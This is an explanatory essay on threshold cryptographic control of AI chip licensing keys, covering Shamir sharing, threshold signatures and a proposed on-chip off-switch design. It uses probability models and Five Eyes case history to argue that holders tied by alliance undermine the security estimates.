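# Threshold control of AI chip keys when the key holders are not independent

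## How a key is split among holders, and what an AI chip key would do

Threshold control splits a cryptographic key among several holders, who each keep one share, and requires a set number of them to act together to use it. A holder may be a person, a company, a state or some other body. Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n holders can use the key, but fewer than k cannot. Banks and cryptocurrency custodians use such rules for keys too valuable to trust to one employee. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, needs at least three of seven volunteers with smart cards to switch on the device that signs the root of the name system.

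Some researchers in AI governance want to put advanced AI chips under a key of this kind. The chips would stop working unless they regularly received a signed permission, and several states or institutions would have to sign it together, so that none of them could license the chips alone. This protection depends on whether the holders are independent, as well as on the mathematics. If the holders are five governments that all take instructions from a sixth, the sixth can license the chips alone.

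### Keys, signatures and the devices that guard them

Public-key cryptography uses a pair of numbers. The private key is a large random number that its owner keeps secret. The public key is computed from the private key, and the owner can share it with anyone. This computation is quick, but in a well-chosen system no practical computer can reverse it. To sign a message, the owner combines it with the private key to produce a short number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature belongs to that message and was made with the matching private key. If someone alters one character of the message, the check fails.

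Anyone who copies a private key can sign anything with it, and nobody can tell the results from genuine signatures. Organisations therefore tend to keep important keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a key, signs with it internally and outputs only the signature. An intruder on a computer connected to the HSM may be able to make it sign things but should not be able to copy the key. HSM products have had faults, and even a perfect HSM would leave the key with a single owner, which is the problem that splitting the key addresses.

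### Shamir's scheme

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a secret. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. The party who sets up the scheme, called the dealer, hides the secret as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and gives each holder a different point on the line.

Take the secret 11 and a 2-of-3 rule. The dealer picks a slope at random, say 5, which gives the line 11 + 5x. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that only the remainder after division by 17 counts, so the numbers run from 0 to 16 and then start again, like hours on a clock. The three shares are:

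- Holder 1: 11 + 5 = 16
- Holder 2: 11 + 10 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17
- Holder 3: 11 + 15 = 26, which is 9 modulo 17

The dealer then destroys the secret and the slope.

Suppose holders 1 and 2 combine their shares. The line goes from 16 at x = 1 to 4 at x = 2, so its slope is −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from holder 1's point to x = 0 gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. Holders 1 and 3 are two steps apart, and the change between their points is 9 − 16 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17, so the slope is again 5. Holders 2 and 3 get the slope directly from 9 − 4 = 5, then subtract it twice from 4 to get −6, which is 11 modulo 17.

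Acting alone, holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope makes 16. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 16, a secret of 3 a slope of 13, and a secret of 11 a slope of 5. Each of the 17 possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer drew the slope evenly from all 17 values. So holder 1 has the same 17 equally likely candidates as a stranger with no share. More computing power does not help, because the share contains no information about the secret.

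The dealer has to allow a slope of zero, or holder 1 could rule out 16 as the secret. The wrap-around at 17 is also necessary. Without it, holder 3 would have the number 26, which equals the secret plus three times a whole number, and could conclude that the secret leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

For a general k-of-n rule the dealer replaces the line with a curve that has k − 1 random coefficients,

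f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (modulo a prime p),

where s is the secret and p is larger than both s and n. Any k points determine the curve. With k − 1 points, every value of s still fits exactly one curve. For real keys p is typically a number of about 256 binary digits.

The scheme's tolerance, t, is the largest number of corrupted holders who together still cannot use the key, which is k − 1. A corrupted holder is one whose share is used or withheld against the rules, whether through choice, pressure, theft or faulty equipment.

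### Signing without reassembling the key

With Shamir's scheme alone, k holders must bring their shares to one machine to sign anything, and from then on that machine has the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this. Each holder computes a partial result from its own share, and the partial results combine into one ordinary signature without anyone reassembling the key.

This is possible because recovering the secret is only a weighted sum. For holders 1 and 2 in the example, the secret is twice the first share minus the second: 32 − 4 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. A Schnorr signature, one of the simplest kinds, is a sum too. The signer takes a fresh random number, the mask, and adds the private key multiplied by a number c that depends on the message. Let c be 3. Holder 1 picks the mask 7 and sends 7 + 3 × 2 × 16 = 103, which is 1 modulo 17. Holder 2 picks the mask 2 and sends 2 − 3 × 4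 = −10, which is 7. The total is 8. A single signer with the key 11 and the combined mask 9 would have computed 9 + 33 = 42, which is also 8. Neither holder saw the other's share, and nobody computed 11. The masks are there to protect the shares, since without them anyone who saw holder 1's contribution could divide back to 16. (Real protocols do the checking on an elliptic curve, and add steps against a holder who chooses a mask after seeing everyone else's.)

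The holders can also create the key without a dealer, who would know the whole key at the start. Each holder picks a random secret, deals shares of it to all the others, and then adds up the shares received. The key is the sum of all the secrets, and no one knows that sum.

A device checks the joint signature as it would any ordinary signature, so a chip designed for a single signer could accept it without changes. In the usual schemes, the signature also doesn't show which k holders signed. The main alternative is a multisignature, in which each holder signs with a separate key. This can show who signed, but in its plain form the checking device must store every holder's public key and count the signatures.

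Standards for threshold signatures lag behind the mathematics. The Internet Research Task Force published a specification for FROST, a threshold version of Schnorr signatures, in 2024. NIST, the US standards institute, has long had standards for ordinary signatures, but in 2026 it has none for threshold signatures. It is still at the stage of a public call for schemes, which it circulated in draft in 2023 and 2025. The call is meant to produce reference material and recommendations, and any standard would come later. ECDSA, the signature type in the chip design described below, is also harder to split than Schnorr, because its formula multiplies two secret numbers and the holders need extra exchanges to do that without revealing either.

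### Forging and blocking

When signing requires k of a key's n holders, corrupted holders can misuse the key in two ways. Any k of them can forge a signature on something that should not be signed, and any n − k + 1 can withhold their shares to block a signature that should be given. Under a 7-of-9 rule, three holders can block a signature because only six remain to sign.

| Rule | Holders needed to forge | Holders needed to block |
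|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |
| 7-of-9 | 7 | 3 |
| 9-of-9 | 9 | 1 |
| 7-of-13 | 7 | 7 |

The two numbers always add up to n + 1. With nine holders, moving from 5-of-9 to 7-of-9 raises the number needed to forge from five to seven, but lowers the number needed to block from five to three. Requiring everyone's signature gives the most protection against forging, but it also gives each holder a veto. Only adding holders can raise both numbers, as the 7-of-13 row shows, and only if the new holders are not simply copies of the existing ones.

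A lost share has the same effect as a withheld one. If fire or carelessness destroys n − k + 1 shares and there are no backups, the remaining holders can never use the key.

### How a chip would use the key

The most concrete account of the chip's side comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. The design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block controls some simple but necessary function, such as an addition or the routing of data, and stores a number called the usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To run, the chip needs an operating licence, a signed and limited permission. A block obtains one as follows:

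1. The block generates a random number of 128 binary digits and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to the authoriser, the party that has the private key.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence valid for that random number only and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the circuit.
4. If the check succeeds, the usage allowance rises by a set amount. Each operation then lowers it by one, and at zero the block stops performing its function.

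The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 10⁻²⁵. The assumptions behind the 36 trillion figure multiply out to under 4 trillion licences, so a match is even less likely. The chip contains only the public key, so taking it apart reveals no secret.

Petrie makes chips off by default because there is no reliable way to send a stop command to a chip that somebody has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. With this default, forgers could run chips that ought to be idle. Blockers could simply decline to sign, and every chip that depended on the key would stop once the current allowances ran out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days as a cushion against network failures. These would also give the other holders some time to deal with a refusal, but a wrongly issued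 licence would last longer too.

The chip is better defended than the private key. One block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy roughly half a per cent of an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits, then repeat the work on every other chip. Someone who stole the private key could instead issue unlimited licences for every chip that accepts it. Petrie's main remedy is to require a quorum of independent parties to cooperate in using the key, together with HSMs, physical access controls and different keys for different batches of chips. The paper also recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, in case an attacker destroys the keys to disable the chips permanently. Each backup could also be stolen, so adding backups again lowers the risk of blocking but raises the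 risk of forgery.

The paper mentions regulators and countries in an international agreement as possible parties, but otherwise leaves open who they should be. It also does not work out what joint signing would involve day to day. Its illustrative figures of a million chips, a thousand blocks per chip and two licences per block per day imply two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, which is too many for people to review individually. Unless the design grouped many requests under one signature, each holder would in practice be an automated signer following a policy, and an attacker could corrupt a holder by corrupting its software without the officials in charge noticing.

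Holders can pass control to a new group by dealing fresh shares of the same key, with no change to the chips. But the public key is fixed in the circuit, so they cannot invalidate the old shares. If k former holders keep theirs, they can still sign for as long as the chips are in use.

A jointly held key could authorise changes to the rules a chip must follow, instead of signing daily licences. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a separate processor that sits with each AI chip and checks that its work complies with agreed rules. Changing the rules would require approval from a sufficient number of stakeholders named in advance, and different kinds of change could need different approvers. Blocking a rule change would be much less disruptive than blocking a licence, since the chips would keep running under the old rules. Forging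 a rule change could be worse than forging a licence, because an update might change the conditions for accepting later updates, and one forgery could then lock the legitimate holders out.

### What exists in late 2026

Jointly held keys for AI chips are still only proposals. Petrie's security blocks are a paper design that would need the cooperation of leading chip designers and years of manufacturing work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after serious work starts. Control by a single company already exists. Devices with a feature called Secure Boot run only firmware, the low-level code that operates a device, signed by the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne think that modified firmware could make existing chips depend on periodic authorisation, though with weaker protection against physical attack.

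Of the relevant U.S. bills, the Chip Security Act is the closest to passing. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to catch advanced chips that smugglers divert to China, not to put chips under the control of a key. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections of the buyer's site would qualify. Rehman objects that inspections on a predictable schedule let a smuggler move the evidence beforehand. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's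 Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill's other options are company attestations and signals from the chip that reveal its location.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed and that they were about to release the full package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip bill seems likely to become law, though its final wording could still differ from the March text.

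Nvidia has started on location checks without waiting for the vote. It will require a certain type of cloud provider outside the United States to run a tool that verifies the identity and location of its chips for government audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Such a check gives officials information about the chip, and they decide what to do about it. An operating licence instead gives the chip permission to run, and the chip stops without it.

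## Where independence enters the security argument

The case for a 5-of-9 key combines a proof that four corrupted holders cannot use the key with an estimate that five corrupted holders are unlikely. The proof does not assume that the holders are independent, though people often confuse it with the estimate and conclude that threshold cryptography does. The estimate usually assumes independence, and it can be wrong by a factor of hundreds when the holders have ties to one another.

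### What the proof covers

The proof that k − 1 of Shamir's shares contain no information about the key applies to an attacker who already has all of those shares. It therefore holds whether a thief stole the shares one at a time, the holders conspired for years, or one government ordered all the holders to hand them over.

For threshold signatures, the guarantee also depends on the limits of computing power. The usual proof shows that if an adversary who controls four of the nine holders could forge a signature, the same method could be used to forge ordinary signatures or to compute a private key from a public one. Cryptographers believe no practical computer can do either. The proof allows for perfect collusion among the four, because it assumes the adversary sees everything they see and dictates every message they send.

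NIST's (2026) call for threshold schemes requires submitters to prove security against an adversary who chooses which parties to corrupt, reads their internal data and controls what they do. The proof may assume that the adversary chooses the parties before the protocol begins. A real adversary could wait. A government, for example, might put pressure on a holder only after seeing what the others were about to sign. NIST would like a proof for that case too but accepts a technical argument. With nine holders there are only 126 possible groups of four, so a cryptographer can usually extend the simpler proof by guessing the corrupted group in advance. This weakens the guarantee by a factor of at most 126, but with hundreds of holders the factor can be enormous.

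All this holds only if no more than t holders are corrupted, where t is the tolerance. The proof gives no probability of that, and once t + 1 holders are corrupted, the protection against forging is lost completely.

An earlier NIST report, *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), points out that a threshold value alone does not show how hard it is to corrupt that many parties. Its example is a bug in an operating system that all the parties use. An attacker who finds the bug may be able to take over every machine with negligible extra effort, and the split key is then as easy to capture as an unsplit key on a machine with the same bug.

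### From one holder's risk to the risk for the key

To say that five corruptions are unlikely, someone has to start from the risk for each holder. Suppose that each of n holders has a probability p of corruption over some period, say a year. Suppose also that the holders are independent, so that news of one corruption does not change the odds for anyone else. The probability of at least k corrupted holders then follows from the binomial formula:

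P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. Multiplying the probabilities assumes independence, because the chance that two particular holders are both corrupted is p × p only if neither corruption makes the other more likely.

With nine holders and a 5% risk each, the chance of exactly five corruptions is 126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.000032. Including six or more corruptions raises the total to 0.000033, which is one in 30,000. A single holder would have a one in 20 chance of corruption, so splitting the key appears to make forgery 1,500 times less likely.

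The probabilities here and below are illustrative, and only the comparisons between arrangements matter. Nobody has measured how often a state or company would misuse its share of an AI chip key, and 5% is just a convenient number.

Engineers have long chosen thresholds with this formula. Junqueira and Marzullo, in *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures*, trace the assumption that at most t of n components fail back to the earliest work on fault-tolerant computing. Its first use in a distributed system was in SIFT, a project to design a flight-control computer system. A designer sets a target reliability and picks the smallest t that meets it. With nine holders, a 5% risk for each and a target of 99.99%, that is t = 4, which gives the 5-of-9 rule. The specification then shows the 4 and perhaps a proof that the system tolerates four faults, but not the calculation that made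 four seem enough, which may be one reason the proof and the estimate are so easy to confuse.

The length of the period matters even when the holders are independent. If an attacker can keep stolen shares indefinitely, each holder's 5% annual risk grows to 23% over five years. The chance of five or more corrupted holders is then 0.033, about a thousand times the one-year figure. Holders can reduce this risk by regularly dealing themselves fresh shares of the same key and erasing the old ones. Shares from different rounds cannot be combined, so the attacker must steal five in the same round.

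### Objections to the assumption

Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, criticized the assumption of independence in *Life is not a State-Machine* (All Things Distributed, 2006). He wrote that many academics would admit to having assumed that component failures are uncorrelated. "This absolutely unrealistic assumption will come back to haunt you in real life," he warned, because outside events often trigger failures. He was explaining why companies struggle to use academic research, and he was concerned with accidents more than conspiracies.

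Evidence on hardware supported him within a few months. All Things Distributed's *On the Reliability of Hard Disks* (2007) describes Bianca Schroeder and Garth Gibson's study of failures among about 100,000 disks, which contradicted the common assumption that disks fail independently. Governments can have allies and take orders, so one would expect them to be less independent than disks.

Alpos (2023), in *Distributed Protocols with Threshold and General Trust Assumptions*, quotes Vogels's remark and extends the criticism to cryptography. Real attacks tend to hit one operating system, one hardware vendor or one version of a program, so they reach some parties together and miss others. Alpos argues that when the only trust assumption is a number, all parties count as identical and designers can't describe these correlations. This seems the most accurate statement of the objection. A 5-of-9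 rule treats all 126 groups of five holders alike, whether the five are strangers or ministries of the same government. Alpos would let designers specify which groups to guard against, instead of only how many parties.

Other versions of the objection go too far, because a threshold protects even against holders who always act together, as long as there are no more than t of them and the rest stay honest. cryptobern's *Consensus Beyond Thresholds*, a post from the Bern group in which Alpos worked, holds that safety by numbers works only if the nodes fail independently. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on using several language models to check changes to computer infrastructure, attributes the assumption of independent failures to classical Byzantine fault tolerance, the theory of how computers can reach agreement when some of them behave arbitrarily. But that theory's central theorem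 covers any f faulty machines out of 3f + 1, including f machines under one attacker's control. The paper's practical concern is still valid, since models from the same family can make the same mistake, and a designer who treats their errors as independent will choose too small an f.

Only the estimate depends on the holders being independent. The proof does not, so a designer can address ties among the holders by changing who they are or which groups of them may sign, while keeping the signature scheme. If the proof also depended on independence, those ties would call for new cryptography.

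Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, propose replacing the fixed threshold with a stated probability of failure. They argue that there can always be more faults than the threshold allows, so any guarantee is at best probabilistic. They suggest giving members from an enemy state a higher fault probability and revising the figures as geopolitics changes. They stress that faults are often correlated or planned, but assume independence to keep their own calculations simple. For three machines that each have a 1% chance of failing, they find that a widely used agreement protocol works 99.97% of the time. Adding a 0.1% chance that a bad software update stops all three at once more than quadruples the probability of failure, from 0.03% to 0.13%.

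### The same risk with correlated holders

Correlation measures how closely the corruption of one holder is linked to the corruption of another. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if neither is ever corrupted without the other. If each of the nine holders still has a 5% risk and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the corruption of one holder raises the risk for any other from 5% to 24% (0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95).

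The correlation between pairs of holders does not determine the chance of five corruptions, so the calculation needs a model of the whole group. A standard choice is the beta-binomial distribution. The model first draws a random risk q that all the holders share for the year, which might be low in a quiet year and high in a year with an international crisis or a serious software flaw. Each holder is then corrupted with probability q, independently of the others.

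The shared risk q follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average risk is α / (α + β), and the correlation between any two holders is 1 / (α + β + 1). The ratio of α to β sets the average risk and, for a given average, their sum sets how much q varies from year to year. When the sum is small, most years are very safe and a few are very dangerous. For an average of 5% and a correlation of 0.2, the sum has to be 4, so α = 0.2 and β = 3.8. The shared risk is then below 1% in about 55% of years and above 50% in roughly one year in 125.

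The probability of exactly i corrupted holders is

P(i) = C(n, i) × B(i + α, n − i + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, a standard function that statistical software can compute. A simpler rule shows what is going on. If someone checks the holders one by one and finds that the first j are all corrupted, the chance that the next one is too is (α + j) / (α + β + j). The chances for the first five are 5%, 24%, 37%, 46% and 53%. Under independence every one of them would be 5%.

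Over all possible groups, the probability of at least five corrupted holders is 0.015, or about one in 67. That is about 450 times the figure for independent holders, although each holder is no more likely to be corrupted. Even a 9-of-9 rule would miss the 99.99% target, because the probability that all nine holders are corrupted is 0.00017, which exceeds the 0.0001 the target allows.

A correlated group also looks safer most of the time. Its chance of a year with no corruption is 77%, compared with 63% for independent holders, because the same average number of corruptions falls in fewer years. A few years without corruption are therefore weak evidence that the holders are independent.

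### Why the pattern of ties matters

The beta-binomial model assumes the same correlation between every pair of holders. Real holders are more likely to form blocs, groups whose members tend to act together. In a simple model of this, each bloc has a 5% risk of corruption, which reaches all of its members or none, and separate blocs are independent. The correlation is then 1 within a bloc and 0 between blocs, so the average over the 36 pairs of holders is the fraction of pairs that share a bloc.

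If the nine shares are split into three blocs of three, 9 of the 36 pairs share a bloc, so the average correlation is 0.25. Each bloc has three shares, so forging under a 5-of-9 rule takes at least two blocs, and the probability is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725. That is about half the beta-binomial figure, even though the average correlation is higher.

If five of the nine holders form a bloc and the other four are independent, ten pairs share a bloc and the average correlation is 0.28. The bloc can forge without help, and the other four cannot forge without the bloc, so the probability of forgery is exactly 0.05, the same as if a single holder had the whole key.

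The slightly higher average correlation does not explain the sevenfold difference. Blocs of four, three and two also contain ten tied pairs, so their average correlation is the same as for the bloc of five. But reaching five shares now takes any two of these blocs rather than one, so the probability drops back to 0.00725. Any summary based on the average alone, such as some versions of the effective number of holders, gives the same value for both arrangements.

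| Holders | Average correlation | 5-of-9: forging | 7-of-9: forging | 7-of-9: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent | 0 | 0.000033 | 0.00000003 | 0.008 |
| Evenly correlated (beta-binomial) | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.057 |
| Blocs of 3, 3 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.00725 | 0.000125 | 0.143 |
| Blocs of 4, 3 and 2 | 0.28 | 0.00725 | 0.0025 | 0.098 |
| Bloc of 5 and four independent | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.0007 | 0.050 |

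Under the 5-of-9 rule, blocking also takes five holders, so in this model it has the same probability as forging.

Raising the threshold to seven makes forging less likely but blocking more likely. With three blocs of three, forging now takes all three blocs, and its probability falls to 0.05³ = 0.000125. But any three holders can block, so each bloc can do it alone. The probability that at least one bloc blocks is 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, or about one in seven. For an AI chip key, that would mean a one in seven chance each year that a bloc could stop the chips by refusing to sign licences. The true risk of blocking could well be higher, because the calculation uses the same 5% for blocking as for forging, even though a bloc can refuse openly and on a pretext, without stealing anything.

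If the nine holders form blocs of four, three and two, the 7-of-9 rule protects less against forging, because the two larger blocs together hold the seven shares needed to forge. A designer cannot detect this from the number of holders and their average correlation alone, and has to compare the bloc sizes with k, the number of shares needed to forge, and n − k + 1, the number needed to block.

These models understate the risk from a deliberate attacker. Unlike disk failures, attacks are targeted, and someone who wants five shares will look for the five that are easiest to get. An obvious place to start is a single flaw or official that gives access to several holders. Brandão and colleagues add that the effort behind an attack may be unpredictable until it happens, which makes it doubtful that a fixed probability of compromise can be assigned to each holder.

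### Adding holders from an existing bloc

Adding holders and raising the threshold can make both forging and blocking harder, but adding holders from an existing bloc may not help. Junqueira and Marzullo give an example with six computers. Two are robust machines at separate sites under different managers. The other four share a room and a manager, and in the example, if one fails, they all do. The most reliable small group consists of the two robust machines and any one of the four. A second machine from the shared room adds no reliability, since it fails whenever the first does.

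Brooker (2023) gives a formula for a similar limit. If each of N computers works with probability A, and all of them depend on a data centre that works with probability D, the chance that at least one is available is D × (1 − (1 − A)ᴺ). With computers that work 99% of the time and a data centre that works 99.9% of the time, two computers give 99.89%. Adding more computers can raise this by at most 0.01 percentage points. The data centre is a common cause, a single thing whose failure affects all the computers. A government with authority over every key holder would similarly limit the security of a split key.

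Adding holders who are not independent of the existing ones can make a key less secure. In the earlier example of three blocs of three under a 5-of-9 rule, the probability of forging is 0.00725. Adding four holders and moving to a 7-of-13 rule raises the number needed to forge or block from five to seven. If the four newcomers are independent, the probability of forging falls to 0.0014. But if all four belong to one of the existing blocs, that bloc grows to seven members and can forge or block alone, so the probability of forging rises to 0.05, about seven times what it was with nine holders.

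## Holders tied by alliance

Someone choosing nine states to hold an AI chip key would probably start with the United States and Britain. Canada, Australia and New Zealand would be easy additions because they are stable, technically competent and far apart. Those five countries form the Five Eyes, the world's closest intelligence alliance. If they always acted together, they would be the bloc of five from the previous section, which can forge or block under a 5-of-9 rule without help. They have not always done so, and whether they did has depended a good deal on what was asked of them.

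### What the five countries share

The alliance grew out of wartime codebreaking. Its two main agencies, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ, both work on signals intelligence, which is gathered from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Britain and the United States signed the founding agreement, now called UKUSA, in March 1946. They extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

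The papers in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) include a revised text, informally agreed by the US and UK agencies by October 1956, that commits both countries to exchange whatever they intercept, decrypt or translate. One country can exclude something only if the other consents. The rule is looser for methods and techniques, which a country may withhold when its special interests require it, provided it notifies the other and describes them well enough to convey their significance. Under an appendix, each side hands over raw intercepts continuously, without waiting for a request.

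By then the organisations had partly merged. Liaison officers could normally go wherever the other country's staff produced intelligence, except areas with material the two sides did not exchange. The two countries used common cipher systems on their joint lines. The signals centre in Melbourne was a British, Australian and New Zealand organisation with a mixed staff, and GCHQ controlled its technical work. The US board in charge of signals intelligence could deal with the Australian and New Zealand agencies only through its London counterpart or with London's approval.

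Later papers, which the NSA released after a lawsuit, suggest that the arrangement became less formal while cooperation grew closer. *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) describes a 1985 NSA review which found that GCHQ had direct access to NSA computers, and that the two agencies divided much of their work through personal contact, without any formal document. In 1993, NSA staff decided that listing everything they shared with Britain would take too many hours, and proposed listing what they did not share instead.

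The agencies also lend each other staff, called integrees, who work under the host agency's orders. An undated memo by an NSA liaison officer complained that some British integrees had begun to lobby for GCHQ. One had drafted an agreement that committed the NSA to help GCHQ. If agencies with such an arrangement jointly held a key, a person on loan from one holder could end up preparing another holder's decisions.

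But the sharing has limits. Kim and Perlin report that an NSA policy revised in 2016 bars the other four countries from "U.S.-only keying materials" and from materials that protect nuclear command and control. A government that holds a chip key share could likewise choose to withhold it from its allies.

It also matters who inside a government holds the share, because an intelligence agency with its own long-standing foreign partners might not treat it the way the cabinet would. David Lange, New Zealand's prime minister from 1984 to 1989, later said he had learned only from a book that his country belonged to an integrated international electronic network, and he called it an outrage that ministers had been told so little.

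### How an alliance can corrupt several holders

Allies may sign or refuse together because they want the same things, without anyone stealing a share or giving an order. If a rival state applied for licences to run a large number of chips, five governments that feared the rival could each find a reason to refuse. Their refusal counts as blocking only if the agreed rules entitle the rival to its licences, which the five could well dispute. This makes it hard to prove that anyone broke the rules, and inspectors would find nothing wrong with the holders' computers.

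Shared access, by contrast, lets an outsider who penetrates one member reach the others. In 2007 Jeffrey Delisle, a junior officer in the Canadian navy, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa to offer his services. He worked with Stone Ghost, a system that the Five Eyes use to share intelligence, and for years he carried material out on a thumb drive, according to WRVO's *A Rare Case* (2012). This gave Russia a view into the shared intelligence of five countries. A court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. It also fined him $111,817, the amount the Russians had paid him, according to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Sentence in R. v. Delisle* (2013).

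Michelle Tessier, a senior Canadian intelligence official, warned at a Canadian spy's sentencing hearing that allies might cut Canada off from some intelligence, according to The Moscow Times' *Canadian Spy Damaged Country's Credibility* (2013). Trinh, in *Former RCMP intelligence official sentenced to 14 years in jail*, reports that prosecutors called the leaks by Cameron Ortis, a Canadian police intelligence official, a betrayal of the Five Eyes partners too. An alliance can also be compromised through a supplier. The U.S. Department of Justice says a defence contractor's former general manager sold eight components to a Russian broker of hacking tools, which harmed both the US government and allied governments that were the firm's customers.

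When allies share access, the risk of exposure grows with the number of members. Suppose each of the five has an independent 1% chance a year of an insider like Delisle, and any one such insider exposes all five shares. The chance of exposure is then 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9% a year. If all nine holders faced the same independent 1% risk but kept their shares on separate systems, the chance of losing five in a year would be about one in 80 million. The bloc models in the previous section gave each bloc a fixed 5% risk whatever its size, so they do not include this effect.

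Delisle could read what the allies shared, but he could not issue orders in their names. A spy like him would threaten a chip key only if the shared network also carried something that controls the key shares, such as administrators' passwords or the software that decides what an HSM signs. Keeping those on purely national systems would remove most of this risk, but it would not address the allies' common interests.

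It would also do little about pressure from the strongest member, which supplies most of the intelligence and much of the military protection. Canada's position in late 2026 suggests how that member could apply pressure. The Washington Post's *In secret memo, Hegseth restricts U.S.-Canada defense relationship* (2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a classified memo restricting defence contacts with Canada. The Pentagon told the Post that intelligence sharing would continue unchanged. Senator Mike Rounds thought the memo mainly affected conferences and social events and seemed meant to push Canada to spend more on defence. But an official from one of the Five Eyes countries told the Post that the United States had already been sharing less over the past year. Cook's *Pete Hegseth’s Pentagon Blasts Canada After ‘Secret Memo’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon published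 a fact sheet days later denying that Canada was "a credible partner".

Pressure can also push allies away. Canada has tried to reduce its reliance on American weapons, and the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a trend among US allies towards greater autonomy in intelligence. A member with its own sources of intelligence and weapons has less to lose by refusing to sign. However, allies cannot quickly replace American intelligence and weapons, and a leader who expects to lose influence later has a reason to use it now.

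### Would they have signed on the same day?

A simple test of whether the holders act as a bloc is to treat past decisions as signing requests and ask which of the five would have signed each one at the time.

| Request | Agreed at the time | Refused, or agreed later |
|---|---|---|
| Admit US warships that might carry nuclear weapons, 1985 | Australia, Britain, Canada | New Zealand refused |
| Join the invasion of Iraq, March 2003 | United States, Britain, Australia | Canada and New Zealand refused |
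| Keep Huawei out of 5G networks, end of 2018 | United States, Australia, and New Zealand in the one case before it | Britain agreed in 2020, Canada in 2022 |
| Sanction Russia, 22–23 February 2022 | United States, Britain, Canada, Australia | New Zealand followed in March |
| Supply intelligence for US strikes on boats, autumn 2025 | | Britain and Canada reportedly refused |

None of these requests would have collected all five signatures at once. This is only limited reassurance, because disputes make the news and routine agreement does not. Ministers from the five countries still meet and issue joint statements. The Home Office's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026), issued in August, has a section on artificial intelligence and national security. The table shows that refusal happens and under what conditions, but it cannot give a rate of agreement.

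New Zealand lost the most by refusing. In February 1985 Lange's government turned away the USS Buchanan because the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that its ships carried nuclear weapons. The United States cancelled joint exercises, cut back the intelligence it supplied and, in 1986, suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty, which also included Australia. New Zealand responded by writing its nuclear ban into law in 1987, and the ban still stands. The two countries' signals agencies kept cooperating throughout, and New Zealand opened a new satellite interception station at Waihopai in 1989. Washington could not have counted on a key share held by New Zealand's prime minister, but it might have been able to count on one held by the signals agency.

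The invasion of Iraq divided the alliance three to two. Shortly before it began, Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, announced that Canada would not take part without a new United Nations resolution. Yet part of Canada's military carried on as if the country had joined. Some thirty Canadian officers on exchange with American and British units stayed at their posts, and Canadian warships remained in the Gulf. Paul Cellucci, the US ambassador in Ottawa, said Canada was giving more indirect help than most countries that openly supported the war.

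The Huawei decisions are closer to what a key holder would face, because they concerned technology and depended on security advice. Australia excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018. Three months later New Zealand's signals agency rejected a local operator's plan to use Huawei equipment. Canada did not exclude Huawei until May 2022. Britain decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the network. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for the equipment, and in July the government banned new purchases and ordered operators to remove what they had by 2027. The United States had failed to persuade Britain to exclude Huawei in January, but it could still change the facts on which Britain had based its decision.

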